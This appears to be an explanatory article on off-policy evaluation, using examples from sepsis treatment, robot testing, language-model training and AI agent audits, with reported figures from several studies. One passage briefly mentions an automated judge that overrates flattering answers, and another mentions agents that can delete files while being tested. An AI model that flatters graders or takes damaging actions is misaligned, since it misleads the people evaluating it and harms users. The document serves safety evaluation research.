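Suppose half of the patients with the same recorded state are mild cases and half are severe. The doctors can tell them apart at the bedside but don't record the difference. A drug reduces the chance of death from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. The doctors give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

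| Policy | Estimated death rate | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 36.8% | 24% |
| Never give the drug | 14% | 30% |

The drug helps everyone, but in the estimates it appears to more than double the death rate, because most of the treated patients were severe cases. This error occurs even though coverage is adequate, since both kinds of patient sometimes receive each treatment, and the action probabilities are correct, since the doctors treat exactly half of the patients in this recorded state. Data from more patients would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

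Gottesman and colleagues explain that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder, so the analyst must rely on medical knowledge. A hospital that collects data specifically for evaluation can avoid this problem by having software choose each action using only the logged observations and a random number, so that no unrecorded reason can influence the choice.

Confounding can also affect less formal checks. The AI Clinician paper reports that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose with the difference in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three showed the same pattern, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended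 doses were small, so this pattern can appear even if the recommendations are worthless.

### Estimated action probabilities

Nobody logs the probability that a doctor will choose a particular dose, so analysts have to estimate it from what doctors did with similar patients. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) says that the quality of an off-policy estimate depends critically on this step.

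Small errors in the estimated probabilities of doctors' choices multiply over a patient's stay. If the model's probabilities are 10% too low for one group of patients, that group's weights after 13 decisions are $1/0.9^{13}$, or almost four, times what they should be. Self-normalising would cancel an error that was the same for everyone, but not one that affects only some patients. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that better-calibrated probabilities led to better importance-sampling estimates. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, doctors make about 20% of the choices that the model gives a 20% probability.

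The analyst also has to decide which patients count as similar. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters to define the states, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The policies learned from the repeats agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. An analyst could therefore reach quite different recommendations from the same records because of a technical choice with no medical meaning.

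### Newer clinical studies

More recent papers often report the effective sample size, and it is often still tiny. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* studied a sedative for critically ill patients and reports that its effective samples were too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. *Smart Imitator*, a method that learns from imperfect clinical decisions, used a much larger dataset, from sepsis patients. Its number of records in the table is the effective sample size for the doctors' own policy, since the two are equal when every weight is 1.

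| Policy | Records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis policy of Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 25 |
| Doctors' most common choice, same data | 3,855 | 167 |
| Dexmedetomidine policy, original patients | 2,531 | 3 |
| Dexmedetomidine policy, second group of patients | 274 | 8 |
| Best policy in *Smart Imitator* | 37,915 | 860 |

A sample of 860 is much better than 25, but the reported results still have problems. *Smart Imitator* estimates that its best policy would reduce deaths from 21.36% to 11.87%, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. A death rate measured directly in 860 patients would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the published margin must leave out most of the uncertainty. The paper's two measures also give opposite results for four of the five comparison methods, whose policies are worse than the doctors by importance-weighted value but better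 by estimated death rate.

A recent reinforcement-learning study, OVISS, addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine, the usual first one. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy would add vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors waited until 0.37.

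Results about a known drug can be compared with earlier randomised trials. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, does this for OVISS. It cites trials and meta-analyses that put the relative risk of death with drugs of this kind at 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). It concludes that OVISS estimated a larger benefit than expected and calls for caution, but adds that choosing the right patients and starting time might explain some of the difference. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* analyses related decisions with a doubly robust method, using different patients for model fitting and evaluation, and repeats the analysis on outside data. These steps reduce the risk of errors from chance and overfitting, but a confounder missing from both data sets would still affect both analyses.

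A randomised trial can deal with hidden confounding directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a study in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch, in random order, between two recommended thresholds for starting vasopressin, norepinephrine-equivalent doses of 0.1 and 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can show whether an earlier start saves lives, but it does not test the policy from OVISS. Its design resembles safe data collection, since both thresholds fall within the range that guidelines and earlier trials have used. None of these clinical papers reports a trial in which doctors followed a learned policy and researchers compared the outcome with the policy's off-policy estimate.

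### Robots on harder ground

Researchers can estimate a robot's very small failure rate by making the tests more dangerous than normal use. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. The original policy failed in about one in 2,800 runs (0.000358). Failure meant falling, colliding hard, getting stuck or running out of time.

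Before each step, the test software placed a bump or dip in the robot's path, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A model trained on earlier runs scored how likely each combination was to cause a failure, and when the risk was high enough, the software chose the riskier ones more often. Write $u_t$ for the terrain at step $t$. The weight of a run is then

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\text{normal}}(u_t)}{P_{\text{test}}(u_t)}.$$

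The same robot policy acts on both kinds of terrain, so its action probabilities cancel, just as the environment's probabilities cancelled in the hospital's weights. The method therefore works even when nobody can compute the policy's action probabilities, but the analyst has to know how likely each kind of terrain is in normal use.

In 119,990 runs on normal terrain, we would expect the original policy to fail about 43 times, and an estimate based on 43 failures has a relative error of about 15%. In the risky tests it failed at least 681 times, because He and colleagues found 681 matched runs in which it failed and an improved policy succeeded. Many more failures can reduce the error, though by how much depends on how unequal the weights are. The improved policy's estimated failure rate was 0.000147, 59% lower than the original's, but it also failed in 335 runs in which the original had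 succeeded.

He and colleagues ran the target policy itself and made failures more common, as in other rare-event simulations, which is the reverse of safe data collection. That is acceptable only because the runs took place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They also treat all 10,000 terrain combinations as equally likely in normal use when computing their estimate, which may not be true of real ground.

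They also tested a physical robot arm that picked up a banana and put it on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.15% of the time (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and the improved one 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). Because the weights were unequal, the effective sample size was only 12.44. Tests that seek out failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects, so the team limited the disturbances and kept people away. They say their results do not certify that the robot is safe where people are present.

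The hospital could copy this approach on a padded practice ramp with nobody underneath, wetting the floor more often than usual and counting falls that injure no one. As with a simulator, the result would apply to the real ramp only if the two ramps behaved alike and the hospital knew how often the real floor was wet.

### A thousand decisions in one answer

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token is a decision, and the developer can log its exact probability instead of estimating it, as is necessary with doctors' treatment decisions. Evaluation is still difficult because each answer can involve a long sequence of decisions.

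Suppose two versions of a model have a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 10, and the exponential rule requires $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, answers. The mean squared weight is a stricter measure, and it is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, if the logarithm of the weight is roughly normally distributed. For an agent that writes 10,000 tokens in one task, even the exponential rule requires about $10^{43}$ runs. Coverage can also fail, because developers often prevent a model from choosing its least likely tokens, so the logs contain no examples of them.

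Training methods face similar ratios, because the model that wrote the training answers is usually a slightly older version of the one being trained. Common methods limit the ratio for each token. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, replaces these with one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length:

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

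Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $|y|$ is its number of tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a true weight of 22,000 has a ratio of only 1.01. The method then limits how far this ratio can move from 1. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, from later in 2025, reduces the influence of extreme ratios gradually instead of cutting them off.

These changes make training more stable, but they don't solve the evaluation problem. If every answer has a weight close to 1, the weighted average is close to the older model's own average, so even a very different new model would look about as safe as the old one. This matters less in training, where each update is small and the new model soon writes fresh answers.

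Developers often don't need importance weights, because they can generate answers without acting on them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating text costs much less than having experts grade it, so it uses a cheaper automated judge and checks the judge against some expert grades for each model. Without these checks, a judge that overrates flattering answers could rank a worse model above a better one. This approach suits a chatbot whose answers stay in a test file. It is harder to use safely with an agent that can send emails or delete files, because the agent has to be tested in a realistic environment, where its actions can do damage.

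### Agents

*The Replay Gap* (2026) examines the use of old logs to predict the effect of switching an agent to another model partway through a task. Replaying the log assumes that the rest of the task would have gone the same way, but the paper found that when a stronger model took over early, its actions diverged from the log almost immediately. Importance weights could in principle correct for this, but the paper explains that the effective sample size collapses over 50 steps. An agent's actions are also free text, so the old model gives almost no probability to most of what the new one would write.

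Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested how badly the standard estimators do on four simulated benchmarks, including online shopping, household tasks and question answering. The logs came from models other than the one they were evaluating. To create target policies of different quality, they replaced between none and all of the agent's actions with random ones, then ran each version in the benchmark to measure its true performance.

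The likelihood ratios of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true performance over six comparisons, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
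| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Learned simulator | 0.82 |

Plain importance sampling tended to rank the worse policies higher. The self-normalised version performed worse than its results suggest, because a single run often received nearly all the weight. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute some of its positive correlations to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent. These estimators used the logging model's token probabilities, which outside developers often cannot get.

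The researchers' own method, a learned simulator, predicts the next observation after each action. The target agent chooses its next action from that prediction, so it never acts in the real environment. The simulator ranked the policies well in all six comparisons, but five of them had only five policies each. In one of the household comparisons, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Versions of one agent that act more and more randomly are also easier to rank than two competent agents with different weaknesses.

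A correct ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is safe enough. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that they measured ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated values. Like other models fitted to logs, their simulator is unreliable for harms the logs don't contain. They suggest using it to choose a few promising agents and testing those in the real environment.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) weights states and actions instead of whole runs, but this still requires logs that cover the situations the target agent would reach. If any are missing, auditors need new test runs, or probes, that reach them, and must again work out how to run those probes safely.

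### Rare outputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of very rare outputs from small language models, with inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. As in the robot tests, they used importance sampling. Their methods searched for inputs that made a chosen rare output more likely, sampled those inputs more often and used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This worked better than extrapolating from the scores that the model gives to possible outputs, and both approaches beat ordinary random sampling. However, nobody has such a precise description of what real users will type, and the method requires running the model under test.

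In 2025, Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour without reweighting. They measured how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each prompt in a limited set, then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling those the model will later receive and on the trend in the highest probabilities continuing beyond the data.

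None of these language-model studies reports a decision to release a model or an agent on the strength of an off-policy estimate of harm.
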